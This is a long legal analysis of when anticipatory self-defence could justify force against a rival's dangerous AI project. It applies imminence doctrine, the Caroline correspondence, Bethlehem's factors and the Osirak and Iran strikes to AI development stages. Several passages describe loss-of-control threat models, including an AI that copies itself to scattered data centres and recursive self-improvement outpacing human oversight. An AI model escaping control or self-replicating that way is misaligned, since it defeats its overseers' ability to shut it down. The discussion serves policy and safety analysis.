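# Where an Imminence Window Would Fall in the Development of a Dangerous AI System

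## Imminence in law and the stages by which an AI system is built

International law forbids states to use force against one another, with few exceptions. States most often invoke self-defence, and many hold that it can begin shortly before an armed attack if the attack is imminent. An attack is imminent when it is close enough, on some measure, to justify using force before it happens. Lawyers developed this requirement with raiding parties, armies and missiles in mind.

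Writers on national security have lately applied the same vocabulary to artificial intelligence. They expect that a state may one day see a rival, or a company on a rival's territory, building an AI system that could do the state catastrophic harm, and that it may consider sabotaging or bombing the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argues that great powers would do this and calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Whether such an attack could be lawful self-defence depends largely on timing. A developer builds an AI system over months or years, and it is not obvious which point in that period, if any, corresponds to the eve of an attack.

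### The ban on force and the right of self-defence

The basic rule is Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty to which nearly every state belongs. It forbids members to use or threaten force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence". A government that threatens to bomb a rival's data centre may therefore break this rule before it launches anything.

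The United Nations Charter allows two exceptions to its ban on force. The Security Council can authorise force under Article 42 without waiting for an attack, because a "threat to the peace" under Article 39 is enough. But any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The United States and China, home to the leading AI developers, are both permanent members, so a resolution against an American or Chinese project is hard to imagine. That leaves self-defence, which Article 51 preserves as an "inherent right" "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

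Lawyers have argued for decades over those five words. On the strict reading, a state must wait until the attack has begun. *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law*, from the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, argues for a wider right but acknowledges that the International Court of Justice took the narrow view in its 1986 judgment on American support for the Nicaraguan contras. In that judgment, however, the Court noted that neither side had raised the question of an attack still to come and declined to rule on it, so the judgment supports the strict reading less than it appears to. The Court's general direction is clearer. According to Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), it has read the right of self-defence more and more restrictively over the years.

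The broad reading starts from the word "inherent". On this view the right existed before 1945 in customary law, the unwritten law formed by what states do and accept as binding, and the Charter left it intact. The United States holds this position. Duke University's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, under which states had, and still have, a right to act against imminent attacks.

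Governments also disagree. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, told Middle East Eye that some states accept self-defence against an imminent attack while others, especially in the Global South, reject it. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, South African President Cyril Ramaphosa repeated that international law does not permit anticipatory self-defence, the Mail & Guardian reported. For a government that takes this position, no stage in building an AI system could open a lawful window for force, however dangerous the system.

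States that do accept the right usually trace its wording to a dispute over the American steamer *Caroline*. In 1837 the ship carried men and supplies to rebels against British rule in Upper Canada, who held Navy Island in the Niagara River. On the night of 29 December a force from the Canadian side crossed into the United States, drove off the crew, set the ship on fire and sent it towards the falls. Britain claimed self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, answered that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". He used these words in a note of 24 April 1841, but they are best known from his 1842 correspondence with the British envoy Lord Ashburton, to which Duke University traces the doctrine. Webster added that even a justified raid must do nothing unreasonable or excessive.

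It is an odd foundation for the doctrine. Webster wrote for the injured side and had good reason to set a strict standard. Contemporaries disagreed over who was right, often along national lines, and *The Merits of the Case* cites a late twentieth-century historian who concluded that the raid hardly met Webster's test. An English lawyer who defended the raid in 1842 pointed out that the rebels had been firing on the British frontier day and night, which suggests that Britain was responding to an attack already under way. But the Nuremberg Tribunal adopted Webster's formula when it judged Germany's invasion of Norway, and most lawyers who accept force before an attack still start from it.

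Modern usage distinguishes *anticipatory self-defence* from *preventive force*. Anticipatory self-defence is force against an armed attack that has not yet begun but that the acting state claims is imminent, for example striking missiles while an enemy fuels them. Preventive force is force against a danger that may arise later, when no attack is imminent, for example bombing a factory where an enemy might one day build missiles. Most international lawyers regard preventive force as unlawful. According to Just Security's summary of his argument, Milanovic holds that a state does not gain a right of self-defence against an enemy's weapons programme merely because the enemy may use the weapons later.

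The two ideas are harder to separate than their definitions suggest because lawyers disagree on what imminence measures. Some count the time left before the attack (the time-of-attack reading), while others ask whether the last effective chance to stop it is about to pass (the last-opportunity reading). Terry Gill, a professor of military law, sets out the range of opinion in Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) and warns that dropping the requirement of a reasonably near attack makes self-defence "virtually synonymous with preventive war". He does not require the attack to be hours or days away. But even when a hostile state is seeking weapons of mass destruction, he would want persuasive evidence that it can launch a serious attack in the foreseeable future, that it has taken concrete steps at least to prepare one, and that only force would stop it.

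Writers on AI mostly ignore this line. The abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy* describes "preventive sabotage". If the sabotage amounted to force, a lawyer would take "preventive" as an admission that no attack was imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write instead of projects that states see as "imminent threats to their survival". A threat to survival is broader than an armed attack. A rival can endanger a state by growing much stronger than it, but the law of self-defence gives the state no right to use force to stop that growth.

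The Charter offers little else for the long period before an attack, which includes all of AI development. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, finds glaring gaps in how the Charter regulates peacetime military preparation, especially when the technology is disruptive.

### Five stages of development

A plan to stop a dangerous AI system before it does harm works only if there is some level of AI progress that outsiders can monitor for and interrupt in time. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this point about a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called for an international agreement whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Where such a level might lie depends on how developers build these systems.

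The systems in question are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers called *weights*. A computer finds the weights by working through data; people don't write them by hand. Anyone with a copy of the weights can then run the model.

The first stage is acquiring computing power, or "compute". The developer buys or rents specialised chips, many thousands of them for the largest models, and installs them in data centres with enough electricity and cooling to run them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb requires. They cite analyses that found a correlation above 95 per cent between the compute used to build a model and its scores on standard tests. Leading AI companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data.

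A *training run* is the computation that produces the model. It starts when the developer begins using a large block of chips to train one set of weights. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error. In reinforcement learning, which comes later in the run, the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success.

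During the run the model may reach a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability that a developer or regulator has decided in advance calls for extra safeguards. Typical examples are the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, to break into well-defended computer networks, or to do AI research unaided. Developers detect these abilities by testing unfinished copies of the model, so they may learn of a dangerous ability some time after the model acquired it.

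*Internal deployment* is use of the model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Staff may use it to write software, run experiments or help design its successor. The most extreme form of internal deployment is *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy and each generation builds the next.

*Release* gives people outside the company access to the model. A developer can run the model on its own computers and let customers send it requests, which allows it to withdraw the service later, or it can publish the weights, which it cannot take back. Theft of the weights has much the same result as publishing them, except that the developer has not chosen it and may not know about it.

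The order is a simplification. Developers keep buying chips while they train, use early versions before training ends, and begin the next model while customers use the last one. A finished model may also cross a threshold late, when someone connects it to new tools and discovers that it can do more than the tests had shown.

### Three kinds of harm

A new model does not endanger another state just by being capable. Hendrycks and colleagues name three ways it could do so: it could give a rival a decisive military advantage, humans could lose control of it, or third parties such as terrorists could misuse it. They call the system at the end of a runaway intelligence recursion "uncontainable". The word is useful for all three harms but means something different for each.

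The paper distinguishes two grades of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" might, for example, have a cyberweapon able to wreck another country's critical infrastructure, but its enemies' nuclear weapons would still deter it from going further. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer face that deterrent, perhaps because its sensors could find every submarine and mobile launcher or because its defences could stop a retaliatory strike. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, describes the end point as one where even nuclear-armed adversaries could not mount significant resistance. A military lead is therefore uncontainable once other states can neither resist nor undo it, and subnuclear dominance does not meet that standard, however much damage it would permit.

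A loss of control is uncontainable when nobody, including the developer, can shut the system down or return to a safer version. Hendrycks and colleagues fear this most from intelligence recursion. They think that even a tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of AI progress into a year, and that human oversight might not keep pace. A single person could also cause a loss of control like this by releasing a capable agent that copies itself to scattered data centres. In their remaining route, companies and armies gradually hand decisions to AI until they depend on it too much to switch it off. Because this process has no specific date, any test of imminence would be hard to apply to it.

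Misuse by third parties becomes uncontainable at two points. The first is when dangerous weights have spread too widely to be recalled, since no government can be sure of finding every copy. The second is the attack itself, if the weapon is a pathogen that spreads from person to person. Hendrycks and colleagues recall Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with sarin gas in Tokyo in 1995 despite limited expertise, and argue that AI guidance could let a similar group do far worse. They report as evidence that some models without safeguards already beat experts on many virology benchmarks. This is a real warning sign, though answering questions about viruses is much easier than making one. Their argument about a strategic monopoly has less evidence behind it, because it depends on systems that do not yet exist.

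Asking when any of these harms would be imminent assumes that it could count as an armed attack. Lawyers dispute that assumption, which is made here only for the sake of argument. The three harms also do not fit the term equally well. A state commits an armed attack in the ordinary sense when it uses an AI-designed weapon against another state, but not when it merely possesses one. If a system has escaped its developer's control, no government is directing it. Some lawyers hold that the definition of armed attack contains no element of fault or intention, so harm that nobody ordered might still qualify, but the victim would have to connect it to a state before using force against that state. In cases of misuse, the attacker is a third party, and the developer's government may have done no more than fail to prevent the attack.

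Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, reject the assumption for the current race between the great powers. They write in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to reach the threshold of an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were considering ordinary research and mass data collection, so their conclusion applies more firmly to the usual case than to a system about to escape control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would write the permission into a treaty. It explicitly provides for "Protective Actions" against states that try to build superintelligence, with narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort. No state has adopted it.

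Imminence matters only when a state resorts to force. Corn and Jensen think that secretly corrupting a rival's training data would probably not amount to a use of force, and that a carefully designed operation might break no rule of international law. If they are right, the imminence test applies to bombs and the more destructive cyberattacks, and a state that wants only to slow a rival's project may never have to meet it.

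## How the legal test fixes the moment for force

A state that strikes before it is attacked has to justify its timing as well as its target. Lawyers who accept anticipatory self-defence disagree about how to justify the timing, and when the danger comes from a project that runs for months, they can differ by months on when force becomes lawful.

### Two readings of imminence

In his 2017 speech *The modern law of self-defence*, Jeremy Wright, then the UK Attorney General, explained how Britain decides whether an attack is imminent. Put simply, he said, the question is whether action is necessary now. A day later, the international lawyer Adil Haque objected in Just Security's *The United Kingdom's "Modern Law of Self-Defence"—Part I* that Wright had merged two readings of imminence, the time-of-attack reading, under which the attack must be about to occur, and the last-opportunity reading,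 under which the last chance to prevent it must be about to pass.

The readings usually allow force on the same day, but Haque gives two cases where they differ. In one, an attack is hours away, but a drone overhead can stop it until minutes before the launch. The attack is imminent, though the defender can still wait. In the other, State A is preparing to send an armed group, which it directs and controls, to carry out attacks inside State B. State B can strike the group while it is assembled but not after it disperses to cross the border. If the attacks are weeks away, State B must wait under the time-of-attack reading until they are close, when it can no longer prevent them. Under the last-opportunity reading, it may strike before the group disperses.

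An AI system able to copy itself would resemble this armed group, since outsiders might be able to reach it in one data centre but not after it had spread to many. The resemblance is limited because State A has already decided to attack and controls the people who will do it, whereas an AI developer may not have decided to attack anyone.

The disagreement goes back to Webster's note on the *Caroline*. Wright told his audience that the correspondence described a threatened attack as "instant, overwhelming", but Haque pointed out that Webster had applied those words to the necessity of self-defence, meaning the defender's need to act. Webster's actual wording therefore fits the last-opportunity reading better than Wright's misquotation does. The wording settles little, however, because, as Haque also noted, the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international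 law, sees no direct connection between the *Caroline* and the modern law of self-defence.

### Bethlehem's five factors

Governments that want more latitude than the time-of-attack reading allows tend to rely on a list of factors. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published the list in 2012 as Principle 8 of a longer set, after discussions with officials from several states that had fought armed groups abroad. The United States endorsed it in 2016, and Britain and Australia did so in 2017. Bethlehem wrote the list for attacks by non-state groups, and O’Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against ‘imminent’ armed attacks*, notes that it is unclear whether it also applies between states. A government that used it against a rival government's AI project would therefore be extending it beyond the attacks it was written for.

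The first of Bethlehem's five factors is the nature and immediacy of the threat. Immediacy makes time part of the test, while "nature" allows a state to consider how the attack would arrive. An army massing at a border gives some notice, but a cyber operation may begin in a split second, and an attack by an AI system could be as sudden. In Just Security's *The United Kingdom's "Modern Law of Self-Defence"—Part II*, Haque treats this factor as the only one of the five that belongs to the legal rule itself and argues that the others answer different questions.

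The probability of an attack, for instance, is a matter of proof. Haque criticizes Wright for naming it as a factor without saying how probable an attack must be before a state may use force. He presumes that Britain would not treat a one per cent chance as enough, but he can only guess at the actual threshold. The lack of a threshold is awkward for AI because governments have no comparable cases from which to estimate how likely a new model is to be used in an attack.

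Bethlehem next considers whether the attack would form part of a continuing pattern of armed activity. Haque classes such a pattern as evidence, since a group that has attacked repeatedly is more likely to be telling the truth when it threatens to attack again. Wright had such groups in mind when he spoke of plotters with a proven track record. According to O'Meara, states have rarely relied on anticipatory self-defence alone against an enemy that had never attacked them. Most AI developers have no history of violence, so this factor would normally count against a state that wanted to strike one, unless that state was already in conflict with the developer's government.

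Such a state would rely most on the likely scale of the attack. The threat of a catastrophe seems to justify acting on weaker evidence than the threat of a border raid would, although the size of a possible disaster is not evidence that anyone is about to cause it. Haque accepts that scale may affect how much proof a state needs, but he would weigh it against the harm that the defensive force might do and the risk of a mistake.

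The last item on the list is the chance of another opportunity to act effectively with less collateral harm. This comes closest to the last-opportunity reading, though Haque thinks it has little to do with imminence. He sees it as a separate limit on force, under which a more harmful measure now may be unlawful if a less harmful one will probably work later. A state that expected to be able to halt an AI project next month with little damage would therefore have a weak case for bombing it today.

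Bethlehem did not say how much weight each factor carries, and the international lawyer Monica Hakimi criticized Wright's speech for the same omission. A government could stress scale and the lack of a later chance to act, while its critics stressed timing and the lack of any earlier attack, and the list would not settle the disagreement.

Wright turned the factors into questions that British officials ask before each use of force:

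1. How certain is it that an attack will come?
2. How soon could it come?
3. How large is it likely to be?
4. Could this be the last clear opportunity to act?
5. Could anything else credibly prevent it?

Asking how soon the attack could come points to the time-of-attack reading, and asking about the last clear opportunity points to its rival. Haque objects that Wright did not say which prevails when they conflict. Wright, then UK Attorney General, did set an outer limit by rejecting the use of force to prevent a threat from "materialising in the first place", although he also said that a state need not know the target or date of an attack if the evidence shows that one is imminent. O'Meara finds this last point troubling, because a state that need not know when an attack will come and regards its enemy as a standing danger could claim the right to strike on any day. A government that saw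 a rival's AI programme as a permanent threat could make the same claim.

### The last window of opportunity

Australia went further than Britain in choosing between the readings. In *The Right of Self-Defence Against Imminent Armed Attack in International Law*, a lecture he gave as Australia's Attorney-General, Brandis (2017) said that the right question is when the "last feasible window of opportunity" to act against the threatened attack occurs. The attacker must be "clearly committed" to launching an armed attack, and the victim must be about to lose its last opportunity to defend itself effectively. A state would therefore have to show that a rival had committed itself to attack, not only that it would soon be unable to stop the rival's AI project.

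Brandis took one of his hard cases from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an expert account of how international law applies to cyber operations. An attacker hides malicious code called a "logic bomb" in another state's software. The code will activate under certain conditions, which are likely to arise, and the damage will amount to an armed attack. Brandis asked whether planting the code already makes the attack imminent, whether the victim must know the activation date, and when the victim's last window to defend itself falls. He thought it unwise to answer in the abstract. The manual's first edition (2013), which O'Meara quotes, does give a test, which is whether a state that fails to act at a given moment should expect to be unable to defend itself effectively when the attack starts.

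A logic bomb is a closer parallel to a dangerous AI system than a missile is, because the attacker may finish work on it long before the harm occurs. But the person who plants a logic bomb has already chosen the victim and the damage, while someone who trains a general-purpose model usually has not.

*Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States* (Wilmshurst, 2005), known as the Chatham House Principles, sets out a similar test. The London institute drew up the principles after consulting a small group of British lawyers and scholars, not all of whom necessarily agreed with them. A state may use force only in an "irreversible emergency", when any further delay would leave it unable to defend itself effectively. It may take into account how grave the attack would be, the attacker's past record, and whether the attacker holds weapons of mass destruction or only materials and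 components for making them. Holding such weapons with no hostile intent gives other states no right to strike, although they may consider how hard it is to determine intent and how catastrophic a mistake could be.

She also explains that the principles exclude preventive force because, when a state destroys a threat before it takes shape, nobody can establish afterwards whether it would have done so. This reason applies especially strongly to AI, since investigators could learn little from an unfinished model in a bombed data centre about what its owners, or the finished system, would have done.

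The International Court of Justice has lent the wider reading some indirect support. In a 1997 case about a Danube dam project, the Court said that a distant peril could be imminent if it was already certain and inevitable. That case concerned a state's excuses for breaking a treaty, and Noam Lubell, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, advises caution in applying its reasoning to war.

### Opposition to the wider reading

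O'Meara doubts that the wider reading has become customary law. When he wrote, only the United States, Britain and Australia had explained their positions on imminence in any detail, and they are not representative of the world's governments. The Non-Aligned Movement, which represents more than half of all states, has explicitly rejected preventive self-defence. Scholars such as Olivier Corten and Mary Ellen O'Connell reject any right to act before an attack, and Tom Ruys, who surveyed state practice up to 2010, found too much consistent opposition to conclude that the right existed.

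Even states that accept the right disagree on its limits. *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024), a restatement by a group of international lawyers, finds some state practice in favour of a last-window test but no agreement on it. Germany insists on imminence but has stated, in a paper on cyber operations, that a state may not strike a prospective attacker who has not yet initiated an attack. France would allow force against an attacker about to launch a cyberattack, if the attack is certain and its potential effects are serious enough.

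Lubell develops the time-of-attack reading further. He requires a "specific and identifiable" threat and a reasonable level of certainty that the attack will occur in the foreseeable future. Critics of the wider reading worry about dropping such a requirement, because a last opportunity can arise long before an attack and strong states are best placed to exploit it. The reply, which O'Meara draws from the lawyers Dapo Akande and Thomas Liefländer, is that a state with no later chance to prevent a severe and highly probable attack should not have to accept it merely because it is some way off.

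O'Meara answers that the wider reading turns imminence into necessity, the rule that force must be the only reasonable option. He thinks this preserves a real limit, since the state must still identify a future armed attack and show that peaceful means would not work. That limit is much firmer for Haque's armed group, whose purpose is known, than it would be for a model with many possible uses.

The strict school also leaves some room for early force. Wilmshurst reports that many lawyers who require an attack to have begun will count advanced preparations as the beginning if the attacker has both the intention and the capability to attack. Graham describes a related idea, interceptive self-defence, which lets a state respond once an attacker starts something that will end in harm, such as launching a missile. On this view, a state that deliberately released a destructive AI system could have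 begun its attack before the system damaged anything.

### What a state would have to prove

Both readings require an armed attack, and Wilmshurst holds that an armed attack must be intentional. If she is right, an accidental loss of control over an AI system could not justify self-defence on either reading, however near or severe the harm. Lawyers who do not require intention would disagree.

When someone does intend an attack, the time-of-attack reading requires evidence of its final steps, such as an order to launch or forces moving into position. The last-opportunity reading allows earlier evidence, but requires proof that the attacker is committed rather than proof that the attack is near. Graham's manual distinguishes what a prospective attacker has done from what others presume about its intent and means, and holds that presumption alone cannot justify force. Training a powerful model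 is an act, but the same training can produce a commercial assistant or a weapon, so an outsider would need further evidence, such as a military plan that depended on the model.

Capability raises a similar problem. A state that waits until an attack is close can usually ask whether the attacker already has the means to carry it out, but a state that acts at its last opportunity may have to show that the attacker will acquire those means and that nobody could stop it afterwards. This is difficult with a model still in training, because its developer may not yet know what it can do. The distinction between weapons and their components in the Chatham House Principles suggests that chips alone would count much less toward capability than a finished system.

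The evidence must also point to a specific attack, though readings differ on how specific it must be. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (2015) describes traditional anticipatory self-defence as requiring near certainty that an attack will happen, and about its time, place and author. Britain and Australia relax the requirements on time and place but still require evidence that an attack is coming. O'Meara would exclude a latent threat, however grave. Even a sound forecast that a rival will one day have a decisive military AI describes a latent threat of this kind.

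Brandis asks for a reasonable and objective basis for concluding that an attack is imminent, judged on all the evidence available at the time. No government has published a percentage for how sure a state must be. Wilmshurst adds that a state should make its evidence public where it reasonably can. Graham warns that if a state misreads the evidence, other states may accuse it of using unlawful force, since there was no attack to defend against.

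### A timing device

Lawful force is no use if it comes too late, and effective force may be unlawful if it comes too early. The device below puts these constraints on one calendar. It is a construction made for this reference, not a legal test, and no court or government uses it. It has four terms:

- S is the day on which an outsider first sees a specific sign of the coming attack.
- R is the response time, which the outsider needs to confirm the warning, decide and act.
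- L is the first day on which the facts satisfy the legal test.
- C is the closing point, after which outside action can no longer prevent the harm.

The outsider can act no earlier than S + R. Force can be both lawful and effective only from the later of S + R and L until C, so no window exists if that later date falls after C. R may be long, because a state must rule out effective peaceful means before it uses force, and diplomacy adds to R unless officials pursue it while the armed forces prepare.

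In an invented case, a hostile government is training an AI system that it has decided to use in an armed attack on a neighbour. On day 130 the neighbour sees the first specific sign of the plan, and it needs 30 days to respond. On day 150 the government spreads working copies so widely that no outside action can stop the attack, and the harm follows on day 200. For simplicity, "about to" means five days on either reading.

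| | Time-of-attack reading | Last-opportunity reading |
|---|---|---|
| First specific sign (S) | Day 130 | Day 130 |
| Earliest possible action (S + R) | Day 160 | Day 160 |
| Legal test satisfied (L) | Day 195 | Day 145 |
| Closing point (C) | Day 150 | Day 150 |
| Window for lawful and effective force | None | None |

On the time-of-attack reading, the neighbour may not strike until day 195, which is 45 days after striking stops helping. Even if it could act within an hour of seeing the first sign, it would have to wait while the copies spread. Some lawyers might treat the deliberate spreading of the copies as the start of the attack, like the launch of a missile, and so allow force from day 150. But day 150 is also the closing point, and from then on the neighbour could defend itself against the consequences but not prevent them.

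The last-opportunity reading fails for a different reason. It would permit force from day 145, before the copies spread, but the neighbour is not ready until day 160, ten days after the closing point. Here a faster response would help. If it took 10 days, the neighbour would be ready on day 140 and would have a window from day 145 to day 150. An earlier sign, perhaps because the developer had to disclose more, would have the same effect.

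An operation that takes 30 days must begin by day 120 to succeed by day 150, so the neighbour might argue that its last opportunity comes before day 145. But day 120 is ten days before the first specific sign. The neighbour would have to begin without evidence of the attack it claimed to be preventing, and most lawyers would call any force it used on that basis preventive.

The example also assumes the neighbour knows that the closing point is day 150. The last-opportunity reading depends on this fact, which may be the hardest to establish in practice. Suppose the neighbour's analysts can say only that the closing point will fall somewhere between day 150 and day 260. If the neighbour strikes on day 160 and the true date is day 260, it gives up 100 days in which negotiation might have worked, and other states can say that its force was unnecessary. If it waits until day 200 and the true date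 is day 150, it is too late. The law requires only a good-faith judgment on sound evidence, not certainty, but a range that wide gives the neighbour little basis for claiming that any particular day is its last chance.

Brandis gives the example of a terrorist group that has planted explosives in unknown places and can detonate them from abroad. Its members are known to stop talking by mobile phone at some point before an attack, and they have just stopped. The government does not know whether the silence usually lasts an hour or a month, so it cannot tell whether its last window to act is closing. Haque's State B is better placed because it can watch the armed group prepare to disperse. For an AI system, when the window closes may depend on facts inside the developer's computers, such as whether copies exist elsewhere or whether staff can still shut the system down, and the developer may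 not be sure of them either.

### Measures short of force

The imminence test does not apply to an operation that falls short of force. Corn and Jensen, writing for the Lieber Institute, think that corrupting training data would probably fall short. In the timing device, L would disappear, and the state would only have to act between S + R and C. That would not help the neighbour in the invented case, who is still not ready until day 160. But a state that used no force would not need evidence of a specific attack either, so it could begin on a much more general sign than the one that appeared on day 130.

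Corn and Jensen do not extend this to every form of sabotage. They accept that some cyber operations could amount to force, and note that many lawyers consider Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, a use of force, although no state has officially called it one.

The rule of non-intervention limits interference milder than force. It forbids a state to coerce another in matters that are the other's to decide. Corn and Jensen think the legality of corrupting data depends mainly on what the saboteur intends to achieve. An operation meant to dictate the other state's choices or deprive it of a protected power may be unlawful even if it involves no force. They think a narrower operation could avoid breaking the rule, but they concede that there is little state practice by which to judge. A saboteur would also struggle to justify its operation as a countermeasure, an otherwise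 unlawful step by which a state may answer a breach of its rights. In Corn and Jensen's view, ordinary AI research is in most cases not an unlawful intervention, so it usually doesn't entitle other states to take countermeasures.

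## Strikes on nuclear programmes as precedents for acting during development

The nearest precedents for attacking an AI project during development are strikes on nuclear programmes that had not yet produced a weapon. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. In June 2025 it bombed nuclear sites in Iran, and the United States joined the attack nine days later. Both countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Israel also bombed a reactor at Al-Kibar in Syria in 2007 but did not publicly acknowledge the raid until 2018, so other governments had no official justification to respond to at the time.

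### Osirak, 1981

Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq, was in the last stages of construction near Baghdad when Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981. The reactor could have helped Iraq towards a bomb in two ways. Iraq might have diverted the reactor's fuel, which was uranium enriched to 93 per cent, pure enough for a weapon. Iraq could also have placed natural uranium around the running reactor, where radiation would turn some of it into plutonium, the other common bomb material.

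Yehuda Blum, Israel's ambassador to the United Nations, defended the raid in a Security Council debate (*S/PV.2280*, 1981). He said that Iraq had received 12 kilograms of the fuel, expected another 24 soon, and could make a bomb from the combined 36. He also said that the rest of the fuel and the laboratories Iraq had bought would have given it a nuclear weapons capability by the mid-1980s, which was still several years away.

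Blum traced Iraq's ambitions back to 1974, when it tried to buy a larger reactor of a type suited to making plutonium, and he said that Israel had repeatedly urged European suppliers to stop helping. A much later piece of intelligence determined the date of the raid. In a statement of 8 June, which the Council circulated as the United Nations' *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981), the Israeli government said its sources had given two dates for the reactor's start, the beginning of July and the beginning of September. The statement argued that bombing the reactor once it was "hot" would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad and hurt tens of thousands of people. It said no Israeli government could have ordered that, so Israel would have had to watch Iraq build its bombs. Blum added that Israel had spared two smaller reactors at the same site because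 they were already running.

This is the clearest case of a government arguing that its window would close long before any attack. But the deadline was less definite than Israel made it sound. Israel gave two dates for the reactor's start, about three and twelve weeks after the raid. If the later one was right, Israel gave up nearly three months in which diplomacy might have worked. Radioactive material also builds up as a reactor runs, so a strike soon after the start would have released much less than one a year later.

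The deadline also concerned the reactor, not an attack on Israel. On the time-of-attack reading, Israel could not have acted in 1981 against a bomb it expected in the mid-1980s. The last-opportunity reading would let Israel make its case, but it also requires a state to show that its enemy is committed to attacking. Blum's evidence was that Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948, had refused to sign an armistice and had called for Israel's elimination. He quoted the jurist Humphrey Waldock, who thought it a travesty to make a state let "its assailant" deliver a first and perhaps fatal blow. Waldock's point applies only if there is an assailant, and most of the Council doubted that Iraq was one.

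Sigvard Eklund gave the UN Security Council a different account of the danger at its *2288th Meeting* (1981). He headed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. He said his inspectors had checked the first fuel when it arrived in June 1980 and found none missing in January 1981. They counted the fuel elements and looked for dummies, so they would easily have noticed a theft. To make plutonium in quantity, perhaps 8 kilograms a year, Iraq would have had to surround the reactor core with a blanket of uranium large enough for an inspector to see. Eight kilograms roughly matches Blum's estimate of one plutonium bomb a year, but the two men disagreed about whether Iraq could have made it in secret. Neither claim was tested, because Israel destroyed the reactor before it ran.

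On 19 June all fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)*. The Council strongly condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter, recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and held that Iraq was entitled to redress. It also called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA, but imposed no sanctions.

The resolution does not mention imminence, so its reasoning has to be inferred from what members said in the debate. The United States told the Council that Israel had not exhausted diplomacy, though its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, also quoted President Reagan's remark that Israel might sincerely have believed the raid was defensive. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) quotes a broader American objection from the same year, that there was no evidence Iraq had launched or was planning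 an attack, and that a state's capacity to destroy another was not in itself sufficient grounds for force. That objection would apply equally to an AI system.

### Breakout time and the time to build a weapon

Arguments about Iran rely on breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb with the stocks and equipment it already has. Weapons-grade uranium is usually about 90 per cent uranium-235, an isotope that makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Centrifuges raise this share in stages, and the early stages take most of the work. Uranium enriched to 60 per cent has already had well over nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90 per cent.

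Iran had built up a stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which shortened its breakout time. Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, said in July 2024 that the breakout time was probably one or two weeks, compared with at least a year under the 2015 nuclear deal.

At the end of those two weeks Iran would have had the material for a weapon but not the weapon itself. It would still have had to turn the uranium into metal, shape it, surround it with explosives that compress it evenly and, for use on a missile, make the whole device small and sturdy enough to survive the flight. Estimates for this work run from months to more than a year, depending on how crude a device the state will accept. It can also be done in small workshops that inspectors never see. Analysts can calculate breakout time fairly well from the size of a stockpile and the number of centrifuges, but it is a poor guide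 to when an attack could come, because it leaves out both the work of building a weapon and the decision to use it.

The two measures can therefore support opposite conclusions about the same programme. A government that wants to strike can point to a breakout time of days, while its critics can answer that nobody has begun to build a weapon.

### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

The evidence about Iran's nuclear programme was mixed when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. A day earlier, the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. But in March the US Director of National Intelligence had testified that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader had not revived the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Davit Khachatryan, an international lawyer, cites this testimony in the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and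 the Collapse of Legal Constraint* and adds that the IAEA had found no proof of a systematic weapons effort.

Israel told the Security Council that it had intelligence from "recent months" that Iran had sped up secret work on a weapon (Danon and Sa'ar, 2025, *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*). Gideon Sa'ar, the foreign minister, called the threat "existential and imminent" and the operation the "last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons", but gave no date by which Iran would have had one. The warning Israel described thus came months before the strike, though its concern about the programme went back decades.

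Brandis's test concerns a state's last chance to defend itself against a committed attacker, whereas Sa'ar asked when Israel would lose its last chance to stop Iran from getting the weapon. Treating the two as equivalent requires the belief that Iran, once armed, would attack or could no longer be stopped from attacking. An article from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law supports the second possibility, on the grounds that defence against a nuclear attack would be nearly impossible once Iran had fielded a weapon. It concludes that Israel's leaders could reasonably treat 13 June as their last feasible opportunity. The article also notes that Iran itself had bombed Osirak during its war with Iraq.

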